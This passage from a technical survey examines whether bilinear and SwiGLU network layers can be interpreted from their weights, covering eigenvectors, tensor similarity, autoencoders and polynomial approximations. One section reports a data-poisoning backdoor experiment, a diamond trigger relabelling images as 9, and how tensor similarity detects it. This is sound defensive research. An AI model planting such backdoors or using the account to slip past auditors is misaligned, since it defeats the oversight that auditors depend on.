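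The finding also weakens the claim that an analysis that reads the weights is independent of data. Pearce and colleagues took their output directions for a model with many layers from SAEs, and a poorly trained SAE would have led them to conclude that the layer has little simple structure.

### Comparing what two models compute

Some questions about a trained model don't require readable parts. An auditor may only want to know whether further training changed what a model computes, and where. Tensor similarity, which Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues introduced in May 2026, answers this by treating two models as vectors and calculating the cosine of the angle between them. For models f and g, it is

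E[f(x) · g(x)] / √(E[|f(x)|²] E[|g(x)|²]),

where E is the average over inputs x drawn from a standard normal distribution. Estimating such averages usually requires running both models many times. For bilinear layers, they follow from the weights. If f and g have a single output each, with interaction matrices Q and R, the average of their product is

2 tr(QR) + tr(Q) tr(R),

where tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. For x₁² and x₂², this gives 1. Each function multiplied by itself gives 3, so their similarity is ⅓. It is above zero because neither function is ever negative. For x₁² and x₁x₂, the similarity is zero.

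For models with several layers, an analyst does the calculation one layer at a time with ordinary matrix products. The calculation can also be restricted to one output, such as the score for a single digit.

Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues tested the measure on classifiers with one bilinear layer, trained on photographs of house numbers from Google Street View. They trained a classifier on the digits 0 to 4, added the other digits one at a time, then removed the 9s from the training data and later restored them. For the output that scores the digit 9, the models from before 9s were added resembled the model from after they were removed, and both had near-zero similarity to the models trained with 9s. Similarity did not drop this way when training continued on unchanged data. The patterns were much weaker when the researchers compared raw weights or outputs instead.

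They then inserted a backdoor, a hidden rule that applies only when an input contains a certain trigger. They added a small black diamond to 10 percent of the training images and changed those images' labels to 9. The trained classifier labeled 96 percent of images with the diamond as 9, but still classified 81 percent of ordinary test images correctly. To measure how clearly a method detects the change, they took the average similarity within each group of models, before and after the attack, and subtracted the average similarity between the two groups.

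| What the method compares | Separation |
|---|---|
| Outputs on ordinary images | 0.09 |
| Raw weights | 0.15 |
| Tensor similarity, whole model | 0.24 |
| Tensor similarity, score for digit 9 | 0.43 |
| Outputs on images with the diamond | 0.62 |

Comparing outputs on images with the diamond trigger worked best, but it requires already knowing the trigger. Tensor similarity detected the change without any images and identified the affected digit. Comparing raw weights worked less well, even though all the models came from one training run, where hidden units are unlikely to be reordered. This result is the clearest practical benefit so far of an analysis that doesn't depend on the choice of hidden units.

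The method needs an earlier, clean version of the model, so it would not help an auditor who has only the final one. It also shows that the score for 9 changed without revealing the diamond. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments give stronger evidence that the method detects changes than that it identifies the components responsible. Averaging over random inputs gives weight to input directions that ordinary images rarely use. This is how the method can detect a backdoor, but it may also cause the method to report changes that would never matter in practice.

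They also followed a bilinear layer as it learned addition modulo 113, where sums wrap around as on a clock. The model fitted its training examples almost at once but only much later began to answer new ones correctly. Tensor similarity separated the run into an initial phase, a memorisation phase and a final solution, and showed that the model kept reorganising after it had begun to answer new examples correctly.

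The largest model tested is a language model with two layers and 2.9 million parameters. Across 101 saved versions, tensor similarity revealed several phases of training, while other measures separated only the earliest versions from the rest. The model has only attention blocks, so the result shows that the method works for other polynomial networks but is not evidence about bilinear MLP layers in language models.

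### Whether bilinear models learn cleaner solutions

None of these experiments establishes whether training a bilinear model produces a simpler computation or only one that is easier to write down. *Structural Disentanglement in Bilinear MLPs via Architectural Inductive Bias* addresses this question by training bilinear, gated and ordinary networks of the same size on tasks with known rules.

For addition modulo 97, the preprint tabulates each network's score for a given answer over all pairs of inputs, then breaks the table down into waves of different frequencies. The ideal table, which is 1 for correct pairs and 0 otherwise, uses 97 frequencies equally. The preprint measures the spread with entropy H, where e^H is the equivalent number of equally strong frequencies. The bilinear network's entropy is about 3.5, equivalent to about 33 frequencies, and the ReLU network's is less than 2, equivalent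 to at most seven.

The preprint's evidence doesn't support its conclusion that the bilinear network comes close to the true rule while the ReLU network memorises a few frequencies. For any frequency f from 1 to 96, the wave cos(2πf(a + b − k)/97) reaches its maximum only when k is the correct sum of a and b. A single frequency is therefore enough to rank the right answer first, and adding a few more increases its lead. A solution with seven frequencies might even be easier to understand than one with 33. A tanh network also had high entropy, which the preprint attributes to noise.

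In the preprint's test on a cycle of 400 points, the networks learned to predict the next point. Multiplying the matrix of a network's predicted probabilities by itself gives predictions many steps ahead. The bilinear network's predictions stayed accurate for about 80 steps, and those of SwiGLU and GeGLU, a similar gated layer, for almost as long. Networks with ordinary activation functions failed within ten steps. But any network that always ranks the right point first would make no mistakes at any distance if its prediction were rounded to the most likely point after each step. The test therefore shows that the multiplicative networks gave more of their probability to the right point, but not that they learned a different rule.

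The experiment most relevant to hidden units used an input with three blocks, x₁, x₂ and x₃. The target was x₁ᵀAx₂ + x₂ᵀBx₃, the sum of an interaction between the first two blocks and one between the last two. In the trained bilinear layer, every active hidden unit contributed to only one of the two interactions, and many units were inactive. Most ReLU units responded to all three blocks. Removing bilinear units could eliminate nearly all of the first interaction while preserving more than 90 percent of the second, whereas in the ReLU network the two declined together.

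A layer could compute the same function without this division. In the simplest case, where each interaction is one product, the target is ab + cd. Here a is a reading of x₁, b and c are readings of x₂, and d is a reading of x₃. The same function equals (a + d)b + d(c − b), in which the first unit reads all three blocks. The trained units nonetheless keep the interactions separate. This is evidence, though from a very small model, that the hidden units of a bilinear layer can line up with meaningful parts of a task without an activation function.

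The target was unusually well suited to a bilinear layer because it is a sum of products and each bilinear unit computes a product. A ReLU network has to approximate each product with several units. According to the preprint, its results may not extend to tasks without this sum-of-products structure.

It also offers a theoretical reason for the separation. Suppose training minimises the squared difference between a layer's interaction matrix and a target matrix, and the layer's matrix already has the same singular vectors as the target. The strength cᵢ of each component then approaches its target sᵢ according to

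dcᵢ/dt = −(aᵢ² + bᵢ²)(cᵢ − sᵢ),

where aᵢ and bᵢ measure how strongly the two input matrices already represent that component. No other component appears in the equation, so one can change without disturbing the rest. The derivation assumes that the singular vectors match, however, which is much of what needs explaining. It also concerns components of the interaction matrix, so it doesn't explain why individual hidden units specialised.

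### Replications and the missing comparison

Independent replications are scarce. Abohwo and Mosen (2025), in *Preserving Bilinear Weight Spectra with a Signed and Shrunk Quadratic Activation Function*, repeated the eigenvector analysis on the same two image collections, comparing bilinear layers with gated layers over five runs. The gated layers used a new activation function that preserves the sign of its input and limits its size. The most important eigenvectors of the two kinds of layer had a cosine similarity of about 0.95, and the similarity never fell below 0.5. This supports the original findings on images, although interaction matrices don't exactly describe a layer that has an activation function. They also trained language models but reported only the models' performance and samples of their text.

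*Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds* (2026) instead trains a separate bilinear network on a language model's activations and reads geometric shapes from that network's weights. This may help describe what the language model represents, but it does not test whether one can interpret the model's own MLP layers from their weights. No one appears to have independently replicated the negation circuit or the low-rank approximations of SAE features.

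There also appears to be no published study that analyses the same trained bilinear model by both its hidden units and its interaction matrices. The three-block experiment examines units without comparing them with eigenvectors, and Pearce and colleagues examine only eigenvectors. The negation circuit would be a good place to start. A researcher could rank the layer's hidden units by their contribution to the output feature, count how many it takes to match the correlation of 0.66 that two eigenvectors achieve, and check whether people can describe those units as easily as the eigenvectors. If one unit were enough, the circuit would be as easy to find by examining individual units as through the interaction matrix.

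## Whether the weights supply readable parts of their own

The interaction matrices describe a bilinear layer exactly, whatever its hidden units are, but they do not come divided into parts, so an analyst still has to choose which output directions to study and how to split each matrix. Sharkey, who proposed studying bilinear layers algebraically in 2023, calls the choice of directions for the layer's two projections "somewhat arbitrary" and suggests using activation data to make it. His preferred method is independent component analysis, which looks for directions whose activations are as statistically independent as possible. Such directions tend to be inactive much of the time, so an analyst would have fewer of them to consider at once.

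### Choosing an output direction

In a classifier or a one-layer transformer, the bilinear layer's output goes almost directly to the unembedding, the matrix that turns the final vector into a score for each possible answer. Each answer has its own direction in this matrix, which is a natural choice for u. But the direction for "swim" mostly picked out grammatical features until the researchers subtracted the average direction of nine other verbs.

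In a deeper model, later layers also use a layer's output. Suppose a layer produces y₁ and y₂, the unembedding uses only y₁, and the next layer adds y₂² to the score. An analyst who used only the unembedding would miss y₂. Pearce and colleagues list this among the limitations of their method. In deeper models, they instead take the output directions from SAEs, which depend on a dataset.

Higher-order SVD needs no data, but it ranks output directions by the size of their weights, so the directions it returns are not unique when those sizes are tied. For a layer with outputs x₁² and x₂², it can equally well return directions that give multiples of x₁² + x₂² and x₁² − x₂².

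This analysis depends less on data than one made entirely from activations. Q_u is exact for every u, so a badly chosen direction still gives a correct description, but of something unimportant. The weights also bound the error from omitting eigenvectors. If the largest omitted eigenvalue has absolute value λ, the omitted part of the output is at most λ|x|² for any input x. In the running example, dropping the eigenvalue 0.76 at x = (2, 1) changes the first output by 3.62, and the bound is 3.82. Pearce and colleagues hope that such bounds could support safety guarantees. An SAE has no comparable bound, because its error on unfamiliar text is unknown until someone measures it. However, the bound is only useful if the omitted eigenvalues are small, and two eigenvectors left more than half of the variance of the negation feature unexplained.

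### Perpendicular eigenvectors and overlapping features

Suppose a layer's output along u is (a · x)² + (b · x)², where a and b are features of length 1 at an angle of 60 degrees. The interaction matrix is Q = aaᵀ + bbᵀ. Since a · b = ½,

Q(a + b) = 1.5(a + b) and Q(a − b) = 0.5(a − b).

The eigenvectors therefore lie along the sum and the difference of the features, so neither feature is itself an eigenvector. If a layer stored a and b as hidden units, both would be immediately visible as the input vectors of those two units.

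An analyst could still find the features by plotting the projections of input data onto the two eigenvectors. An input along a has projections of 0.87 and 0.5, and an input along b has projections of 0.87 and −0.5, so the two features would form separate clusters. Pearce and colleagues expect some features to be split among several eigenvectors in this way, and suggest studying which eigenvectors are active together, which requires running the model.

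The problem persists even when features barely overlap. The table below gives the angle between each feature and its nearest eigenvector when the output is s(a · x)² + t(b · x)².

| Angle between a and b | Strengths s and t | From a to nearest eigenvector | From b to nearest eigenvector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60° | 1 and 1 | 30° | 30° |
| 84° | 1 and 1 | 42° | 42° |
| 60° | 2 and 1 | 15° | 45° |
| 84° | 2 and 1 | 6° | 12° |

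When the two features have equal strengths, the eigenvectors lie along their sum and difference, however small the overlap. The eigenvectors come close to the features only when the overlap is small and the strengths differ clearly. This fits what Pearce and colleagues expect, that perpendicular eigenvectors will be harder to interpret when an interaction matrix has many important eigenvalues, since some of those eigenvalues are then likely to be similar.

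Features in superposition must overlap, because a space cannot contain more perpendicular directions than it has dimensions. In the toy model described earlier, a network stored five features as the corners of a pentagon in two dimensions. If a bilinear layer squared the input's component along each feature direction and added the results, its interaction matrix would be 2.5 times the identity matrix. Every direction is an eigenvector of that matrix, so an eigendecomposition would return an arbitrary perpendicular pair. The pentagon cannot be recovered from the layer's output, 2.5|x|², because it depends only on the input's length.

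Hidden units do not reliably reveal the features either, because a layer could also compute the 60-degree example with units that read (a + b)/√2 and (a − b)/√2. A single output does not provide enough information to distinguish these cases, so no method of splitting Q can recover the features without a further assumption.

### Eigenvectors that respond to several things

An eigenvector's contribution, λ(e · x)², is the same for x and −x. If the two ends of a direction represent different things, the eigenvector responds to both, as with the digit-1 eigenvector that combined strokes of two slopes. *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds* presents this symmetry as an advantage when both ends encode a single concept, because an ordinary SAE would need two dictionary directions for it.

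A layer can still distinguish signs by combining eigenvectors. With a bias, for example, it can compute x₁ as ¼(x₁ + 1)² − ¼(x₁ − 1)². Someone who read the two eigenvectors separately would see the feature mixed with a constant in each, even though the layer outputs the feature unchanged.

Squaring also allows unrelated features to share an eigenvector. Suppose the desired output is x₁² + x₂² and the two features never occur together. Then x₁x₂ is always zero in the training data, so (x₁ + x₂)² and (x₁ − x₂)² each give the right output with one hidden unit instead of two. Each has a single eigenvector with a nonzero eigenvalue, which responds to both features. Pearce and colleagues predict that if each MNIST digit occupied only one quadrant of the image, eigenvectors would contain separate features for all four quadrants. They expect features to share eigenvectors in language models too,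 where most features are absent at any given position.

Bricken and colleagues made a similar argument about a single neuron and four features that never occur together. In the bilinear version, the polysemantic eigenvector describes the layer correctly, because the layer would output (x₁ + x₂)² if both features occurred together. A different decomposition would not make the layer treat the features separately, so the layer would have to be trained differently.

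### Using several outputs together

The 60-degree example becomes solvable with a second output. Let the first interaction matrix be Q₁ = aaᵀ + bbᵀ, as before, and the second Q₂ = aaᵀ + 2bbᵀ. Then Q₂ − Q₁ = bbᵀ and 2Q₁ − Q₂ = aaᵀ, so combining the matrices gives both features exactly. Eigendecomposing each matrix separately doesn't recover them. If a points at 0 degrees and b at 60, the eigenvectors of Q₁ are at 30 and 120 degrees, and those of Q₂ are at 45 and 135.

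To find these combinations without knowing the features, an analyst can look for values of t at which

Q₂ − tQ₁ = (1 − t)aaᵀ + (2 − t)bbᵀ

has only one nonzero eigenvalue. This happens at t = 1 and t = 2. The method requires the two outputs to use the features in different proportions, and it assumes that each part is a square. If parts can also be products of two different readings, other answers are possible in two dimensions, though that freedom mostly disappears in larger layers.

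When there are more features than dimensions, whether the weights can reveal the features depends on the size of the space of interaction matrices. In a plane, the squares of any three non-parallel directions can be combined to give every possible 2 × 2 interaction matrix, so adding outputs could not reveal the pentagon. For 512 inputs, the space of interaction matrices has 131,328 dimensions, so its size does not rule out distinguishing 2,048 features.

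Pearce and colleagues describe a simpler way to use several outputs. They choose a set of output directions, find the eigenvectors for each, and rewrite the whole bilinear tensor in terms of these eigenvectors, correcting for overlap between the output directions. The method relaxes the constraint somewhat, because eigenvectors from different outputs don't have to be perpendicular. But it still decomposes each matrix separately, and in the example it would return the directions at 30, 45, 120 and 135 degrees.

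Decomposing the whole tensor into as few products as possible would avoid this problem, but it may lead back to the hidden basis. The hidden units are already a list of products, and the function of a wide layer probably determines them, in which case a search for an equally short list will return the same units. The search would then show only that no other basis of that size exists.

Pearce and colleagues suggest applying sparse dictionary learning to the tensor instead. This means finding a large set of input directions, possibly more than there are hidden units, such that each interaction matrix can be described with only a few pairs of them. The method could separate features that share a hidden unit, and it would need no text. They propose it as a promising direction but report no results. It also adds a preference for sparse descriptions, which the weights do not imply. This preference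 is reasonable, but SAEs impose the same one on activations.

### What bilinear autoencoders have tested

Bilinear autoencoders apply related ideas to a language model's activations. They approximate xxᵀ, the table of all pairwise products of the activation vector x's coordinates, whereas an ordinary SAE approximates x itself. For x = (2, 1), the table has rows (4, 2) and (2, 1). Each dictionary entry i is an interaction matrix Qᵢ with activation zᵢ = xᵀQᵢx, and the approximation is Σᵢ zᵢQᵢ.

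An entry can describe more than a direction. If its matrix has two equal positive eigenvalues and the rest are zero, its activation is constant on circles in the plane of the two eigenvectors. The entry can then identify the plane of a circular arrangement, which a linear dictionary would need several directions to cover.

Dooms and Gauderis trained bilinear autoencoders with 16,384 entries on one layer of Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model. In one version, a bottleneck forced the entries to combine, and the weights showed which ones interacted. They combined groups of ten entries and displayed text along the three most important eigenvectors of each combination. In one case, the first digits of years formed an off-centre circle. They inspected about 50 candidates by eye and published the most interesting. Most concepts seemed to be represented linearly, though roughly half of the candidates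 showed some nonlinear structure.

The follow-up paper, *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds*, uses a newer Qwen model with 0.8 billion parameters to compare three kinds of entry: a single square, a combination of a few squares from a shared list, and a combination of any number of them. The unrestricted entries gave the lowest reconstruction error and the single squares the highest. However, most unrestricted entries had full rank, meaning all their eigenvalues were nonzero. Five eigenvectors captured most combinations of a few squares well. The paper concludes that low-dimensional structure does not emerge unless the training objective requires it.

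The same paper trained autoencoders that differed only in how strongly training encouraged sparse activations. Individual dictionary entries agreed by only 15 to 50 percent, but the spaces the dictionaries covered agreed by more than 90 percent when the sparsity settings were similar. Some disagreement is expected because different penalties favor different entries. Still, this is the closest available test of whether a quadratic description has natural parts of its own, and it suggests that the space a dictionary covers is much more stable than its individual entries. The paper suggests asking which decomposition is interpretable instead of which one is true.

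These experiments use the autoencoder's weights, so they don't show whether the interaction matrices of a trained MLP layer would divide in the same way. Neither paper tests whether changing an entry's activity changes the model's behaviour as the entry's description predicts.

*From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues, 2026) gives a criterion for choosing among equally exact descriptions. The criterion adds the length of a description, including how its parts connect, to the effort of explaining those parts to a person. Splitting a model differently is an improvement only if it shortens the description by more than it increases that effort. For the negation circuit, the product of sentiment and negation is a shorter description than two squares. In the 60-degree example, the features and the eigenvectors both give two squares, so the descriptions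 are about equally long, and the choice depends on which directions mean something to a person.

Gauderis and colleagues acknowledge that mathematical simplicity does not guarantee human understanding. They rely on the conjecture that people can understand most of the important behaviour of a model that performs well, so compressing the model tends to reveal familiar concepts. If the conjecture is wrong for some model, even an exact and compact account of its weights could be unreadable.

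### Stacking layers

Stacking layers adds to these single-layer difficulties, because each layer doubles the polynomial's degree and so increases the number of coefficients. With 768 inputs, one output has 295,296 coefficients after one layer, about 14.6 billion after two and about 3 × 10¹⁸ after three.

Tracing eigenvectors backwards, as Pearce and colleagues do, avoids writing out these coefficients but produces a branching tree of eigenvectors. If the second layer's output is Σᵢ λᵢ(eᵢ · h)², where h is the first layer's output, tracing each eᵢ back to the input gives

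Σᵢ λᵢ(Σⱼ μᵢⱼ(gᵢⱼ · x)²)²,

where gᵢⱼ and μᵢⱼ are the first layer's eigenvectors and eigenvalues for the direction eᵢ. With a width of 300, two layers produce up to 90,000 input directions for each digit, and three produce 27 million. Keeping only two eigenvectors at each step would still leave about 4.3 billion in a model with 32 layers.

Dooms, Gauderis and colleagues (2025), in *Compositionality Unlocks Deep Interpretable Models*, showed how to analyse a stack of layers without building the tree or the full polynomial. They treat each layer as receiving two copies of the previous layer's output, so a network with L layers contains 2ᴸ copies of its input when written out in full. All copies of a layer have the same weights, so one calculation per layer covers them all.

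The procedure first goes through the layers from input to output, rewriting each layer's weights as perpendicular rows of length 1 and moving the remaining factor into the next layer. This leaves the network's function unchanged. It then works from output to input, calculating how much each hidden direction contributes to the weights of the complete polynomial. Finally, it removes the least important directions, with a bound on the resulting error in the polynomial. The running time grows linearly with depth and with the fourth power of the width, while memory grows with the cube of the width. At a width of 4,096, one layer's array has about 69 billion entries, or about 275 gigabytes at four bytes each.

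A layer's largest outputs may have no effect later, so it matters to analyze the network as a whole. If a layer computes 100x₁² and x₂², and the next layer uses only the second, an analysis of the first layer alone would rank the unused output highest. Dooms and colleagues measured this effect in a classifier with three bilinear layers, each 256 wide, trained on photographs of house numbers. The table gives the effective number of important directions at each point in the network.

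| Location | Each layer analysed separately | Whole network analysed together |
|---|---|---|
| Input to the first layer | 83.4 | 2.1 |
| Input to the second layer | 165.9 | 3.3 |
| Input to the third layer | 100.5 | 13.3 |
| Output of the third layer | 229.2 | 5.7 |

Removing about 70 percent of the hidden directions did not lower the classifier's accuracy of about 85 percent. Unexpectedly, in what remained of the first two layers, products with the constant bias input made up about 90 percent of the size of the interaction matrices. Multiplying by a constant is a linear operation, so the researchers could treat these layers as almost linear and trace the third layer's eigenvectors back to the pixels, where they looked like digits.

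This shows that a stack of moderate width can be analyzed exactly. It is weaker evidence that people can read computations spread over many layers, because this network performed few such computations. A network with one bilinear layer reached 83.8 percent, so the two extra layers added less than two percentage points. Dooms and colleagues expect complex interactions across several layers to be harder to interpret.

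### Normalisation and attention

Language models usually normalise a vector before each layer, most simply by dividing it by its root-mean-square size r. Division is not a polynomial operation, but it barely complicates the analysis of a single bilinear layer without biases. The output along u becomes xᵀQ_u x / r², so the eigenvectors' contributions keep their relative sizes. With biases, the quadratic, linear and constant terms scale differently, so their balance depends on r. In a stack, each layer divides by a different quantity that depends on the earlier layers, and the whole network is no longer a polynomial.

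Dooms and colleagues avoided this by dividing by an average size that is fixed after training, so they could merge it into the neighbouring weights. Merging a fixed size into the weights of a language model that normalises each vector by its own size would only approximate that model.

Softmax attention is a greater obstacle. It turns scores into positive weights that add up to 1. Scores of 2 and 0 become about 0.88 and 0.12, and scores of 4 and 0 become about 0.98 and 0.02. No polynomial can reproduce this for all scores, because the weights stay between 0 and 1, while any non-constant polynomial grows without limit. Sharkey's expansion treats each head's attention pattern as a given matrix. The expansion is exact for a fixed pattern, but the analyst has to run the model to learn how much information comes from each earlier word.

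Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues instead changed the attention mechanism. If each of their two linear attention patterns multiplies a query by a key, one layer is a polynomial of degree five and two layers reach degree 25. Exact comparison remains possible because the model is still a polynomial, though a person could hardly read the expanded form.

*Tensor Methods for Language Models* describes an alternative called TensorLens, which keeps softmax and normalisation. TensorLens writes an entire transformer as one linear operator, with an entry for every pairing of an input coordinate at one position with an output coordinate at another. The operator changes with the input, so an analyst needs a new one for each text. For a text of 1,000 tokens and a model of width 4,096, the operator would have about 1.7 × 10¹³ entries.

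## Whether either view holds for SwiGLU models

Few widely used language models have bilinear layers. According to *Prox* (2026), SwiGLU remains the most widely adopted gated layer, used in models such as Qwen3, Llama 3 and Mistral. *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (2026) adds DeepSeek-V2 and Kimi K2. Qwen3 and Kimi K2 both appeared in 2025. *Confidence-Adaptive SwiGLU for Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) also lists 2025 releases from OpenAI and the developers of GLM among the mixture-of-experts models with SwiGLU layers. Mixture-of-experts models send each token through only a few of many alternative MLP blocks.

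Not all language models use SwiGLU. Gerstner and Schütze note that Gemma, Google's family of open models, uses GeGLU, which replaces Swish with GELU. Developers of closed models generally do not publish their layer designs, so outsiders cannot tell whether the most capable models use SwiGLU.

### The bilinear half of a SwiGLU layer

The Swish function is the sum of a linear function and an even function, meaning one that has the same value at z and −z:

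swish(z) = z/2 + (z/2) tanh(z/2).

Swish splits into z/2 and an even function, because swish(z) = z/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) and 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) equals ½ + ½ tanh(z/2). *FESC* (2026), a paper on running models on private data, uses this symmetry so it only has to fit a polynomial to the even part. GELU splits the same way.

In a SwiGLU layer, z is the gate reading v_a · x. Multiplying both terms by the other reading, w_a · x, splits each hidden unit's value into a bilinear half, ½(w_a · x)(v_a · x), and a remainder. An analyst can calculate interaction matrices for the bilinear half exactly as for a bilinear layer. This analysis misses the remainder, whose size relative to the bilinear half is |tanh(z/2)|.

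| Gate reading z | z/2 | Even part | swish(z) | Even part relative to z/2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | −2 | 1.93 | −0.07 | 96% |
| −1 | −0.5 | 0.23 | −0.27 | 46% |
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.11 | 10% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.23 | 0.73 | 46% |
| 4 | 2 | 1.93 | 3.93 | 96% |

The bilinear half alone therefore describes the unit well only when the gate reading is small. When the gate reading is large and positive, the remainder nearly doubles the bilinear half, so the unit computes almost the full product of its two readings. When the gate reading is large and negative, the remainder cancels the bilinear half.

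In the running example, the SwiGLU layer's output at x = (2, 1) was (2.43, 1.95). The bilinear half contributes (2.5, 0.5) and the remainder contributes (−0.07, 1.45). The bilinear half alone is close to the first output, because the two units' remainders happen to nearly cancel there, but it is far from the second.

If there are no biases, the function the layer computes determines the split. Replacing x with −x leaves the bilinear half unchanged and reverses the sign of the remainder, so the average of the layer's outputs at x and −x is exactly the bilinear half. In the example, the outputs at (2, 1) and (−2, −1) are (2.43, 1.95) and (2.57, −0.95), which average to (2.5, 0.5). Two SwiGLU layers that compute the same function therefore have the same interaction matrices, so these matrices are as independent of the choice of hidden units as they are in a bilinear layer.

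However, two SwiGLU layers with the same interaction matrices can compute very different functions. Flipping the signs of both input vectors of a unit leaves the product of its readings unchanged but flips the sign of the remainder. For example, if a unit's readings are w_a · x = 3 and v_a · x = 4, its value is 3 × swish(4), or 11.78. After the flip, the readings are −3 and −4, and the value is 0.22. The interaction matrix shows that two features interact, but not which sign of the gate reading gives the interaction a large effect.

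The remainder also contains interactions that no matrix can represent. For small z, the even part is approximately z²/4, so the largest omitted term in a unit is ¼(w_a · x)(v_a · x)². This term is a product of three dot products with x, so it can combine three different features. Sharkey's argument that pairs of features can be studied separately and the results added up does not cover such terms.

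An analyst can still get an exact matrix for any single input by fixing the factors by which Swish multiplies the gate readings, as Arora and colleagues do when ranking neurons. In the running example, the factors at (2, 1) are 0.73 and 0.12, so the first output's matrix has rows (0.73, −0.12) and (−0.12, −0.02). At (4, 1), the rows are (0.95, −0.12) and (−0.12, −0.24). The bilinear layer has the same matrix for every input, with rows (1, −1) and (−1, 5). For SwiGLU, the analyst has to run the model to find each matrix and can't assume that it applies to any other text.

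The gate also removes most of the freedom to choose other hidden units. An analyst can no longer swap w_a with v_a or rescale v_a, and can only multiply w_a by a nonzero number and divide p_a by the same number. Different units can compute the same function only in special cases, such as when two units share a gate vector. The worry that a layer has no privileged units therefore hardly applies to SwiGLU, and neuron-level analysis of such models has had some success, as described earlier.

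### How large gate readings are

How much the bilinear half leaves out depends on the gate readings of trained models. *Is SwiGLU's Open Positive Tail Necessary?* (Ge, Yang and Nie, 2026) measured these readings in language models with 9 million and 30 million parameters. It counted the readings above 0.88, where the remainder is at least 41 percent of the bilinear half, and calculated their contribution to the sum of the squared hidden values.

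| Model | Share of gate readings above 0.88 | Their share of the squared hidden values |
|---|---|---|
| 9 million parameters | 2.7% | 49.0% |
| 30 million parameters | 5.0% | 54.9% |

Most of the other gate readings may be small, although some could be strongly negative. But the few large readings account for about half of the squared norm of the hidden vector. An analyst who looked only at how often gate readings are small would conclude that the layers are nearly bilinear and miss much of what they compute.

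Ge and colleagues also changed how the trained models respond to positive gate readings, without further training. Capping the response raised the loss by 0.12 in the larger model and 0.03 in the smaller one. Removing it raised the loss by 0.96 and 0.40, respectively. Both models therefore depend on the part of Swish far from zero, but two small models aren't enough to tell whether this dependence keeps growing with size.

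Some measurements exist for larger models, but they cover an unusual kind of token. In many language models, one MLP block gives the first token of a text a few extremely large activations. *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (2026) uses randomly generated sequences to compare the vector of gate readings with the vector of Swish outputs for this token and block. If every reading were close to zero, Swish would halve each one, giving a cosine similarity of 1 and a length ratio of 0.5. If every reading were large and positive, both numbers would be 1.

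| Model | Cosine similarity | Output length divided by input length |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B | 0.97 | 0.81 |
| DeepSeek-R1-8B | 0.92 | 0.77 |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 0.86 | 0.62 |
| Ministral-3-3B | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| QwQ-32B | 0.30 | 0.12 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.23 | 0.16 |

None of the six models matches the pattern for small readings. In LLaMA-2-7B, the gates with the largest readings are mostly open, so the full product would describe the block fairly well for this token. In QwQ-32B and Qwen2.5-1.5B, Swish removes most of the vector, so most of the vector's length comes from negative readings, which a bilinear layer with the same weights would keep. The first token is a poor guide to ordinary words, but the table shows that different models can require opposite approximations even at the same layer position.

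*PowLU* (2026) gives another reason to expect some large gate readings. It reports that SwiGLU produces many extreme values during training because the product of the two projections grows roughly quadratically when gate readings are large and positive. The most useful evidence for an analyst would be the distribution of gate readings over ordinary text in a large model, with each reading weighted by its effect on the output.

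### Approximating the layer with a polynomial

Finding the quadratic function closest to the whole layer works better than discarding the remainder. Nora Belrose and Alice Rigg derive formulas for this in *Converting MLPs into Polynomials in Closed Form*. They assume the input x is normally distributed with a known mean and covariance, and find the polynomial with the smallest average squared error. This is an ordinary regression with the products x_i x_j as extra variables.

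A regression usually needs a sample of data, but if x is normally distributed, the analyst can calculate the required averages from the weights. Every reading of x is then normally distributed too. One such average is that of an activated reading multiplied by x_i x_j. Belrose and Rigg prove that each of these averages reduces to one-dimensional integrals over the single reading inside the activation function. In a gated layer, the second reading is one more factor in the product, so the same theorem applies.

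The result is simple for a SwiGLU unit whose two readings are independent and have a mean of zero. The best quadratic approximation is

(w_a · x)(c + ½ v_a · x),

where c is the average of the even part of Swish. The approximation therefore consists of the bilinear half and a linear term. If the gate reading has a standard deviation of 1, c is about 0.21. With w_a · x = 1, the approximation is then 0.71 at a gate reading of 1, where the true value is 0.73. At a gate reading of −2, however, it gives −0.79, and the true value is −0.24. A quadratic function cannot keep the gate closed on one side.

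The following table gives the share of such a unit's mean squared value that each description accounts for.

| Standard deviation of the gate reading | Bilinear half alone | Best quadratic approximation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 97% | 98% |
| 0.5 | 87% | 91% |
| 1 | 70% | 82% |
| 2 | 57% | 78% |
| Very large | 50% | 82% |

Even if gates were always fully open or fully closed, a quadratic function would account for about four fifths of the unit's mean squared output. That may be enough to find the main features a unit responds to, but it is far from the exact description that makes bilinear layers attractive. The approximation could be better or worse for a whole trained layer, since its readings are neither independent nor normally distributed.

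Belrose and Rigg tested their method on a ReLU network with one hidden layer, trained on MNIST. Quadratic approximations explained more than 95 percent of the variance in its outputs. Between about 500 and 1,000 training steps, the linear approximation began to fail while the quadratic one stayed nearly as good as before. Belrose and Rigg interpret this as a phase in which the network learns mostly quadratic features.

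They also checked whether an approximation captures what the original network depends on. They calculated the linear approximation's ten main input directions and removed some or all of them from every test image. Removing four brought the ReLU network's accuracy below 50 percent, and removing all ten left it close to chance, although people could still read the digits. This is good evidence that a polynomial can reveal something about the network it approximates. But the evidence comes from the linear approximation, which has no interaction matrices, and from a data set that even linear models can classify.

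The quadratic approximation was harder to calculate in practice than in theory. For MNIST, the regression has over 300,000 variables, and their covariance matrix has about 95 billion entries. Belrose and Rigg therefore started from the solution for the simplest normal distribution, then adjusted it by training on artificial samples that resemble the ten digits. They derived formulas for gated layers but did not test any, and left transformers to future work.

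A higher-degree polynomial would reduce the error, but Belrose and Rigg consider degree two the highest that is practical for large layers. If an analyst replaces Swish with a quadratic function, each hidden unit becomes cubic, because it multiplies the result by another linear function of the input. With 4,096 inputs, a single output then has about 11.5 billion coefficients, compared with 8.4 million for a quadratic function.

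Research on encrypted computation shows what an accurate polynomial version of a large model involves. Fully homomorphic encryption lets a server compute on data without decrypting it, but the usual schemes allow only additions and multiplications, so every activation function has to become a polynomial or a series of polynomial steps. *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation for Privacy-Preserving Llama 3 8B Inference* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) does this for all 32 layers of a SwiGLU model. The system takes about six minutes to process 128 tokens on one GPU.

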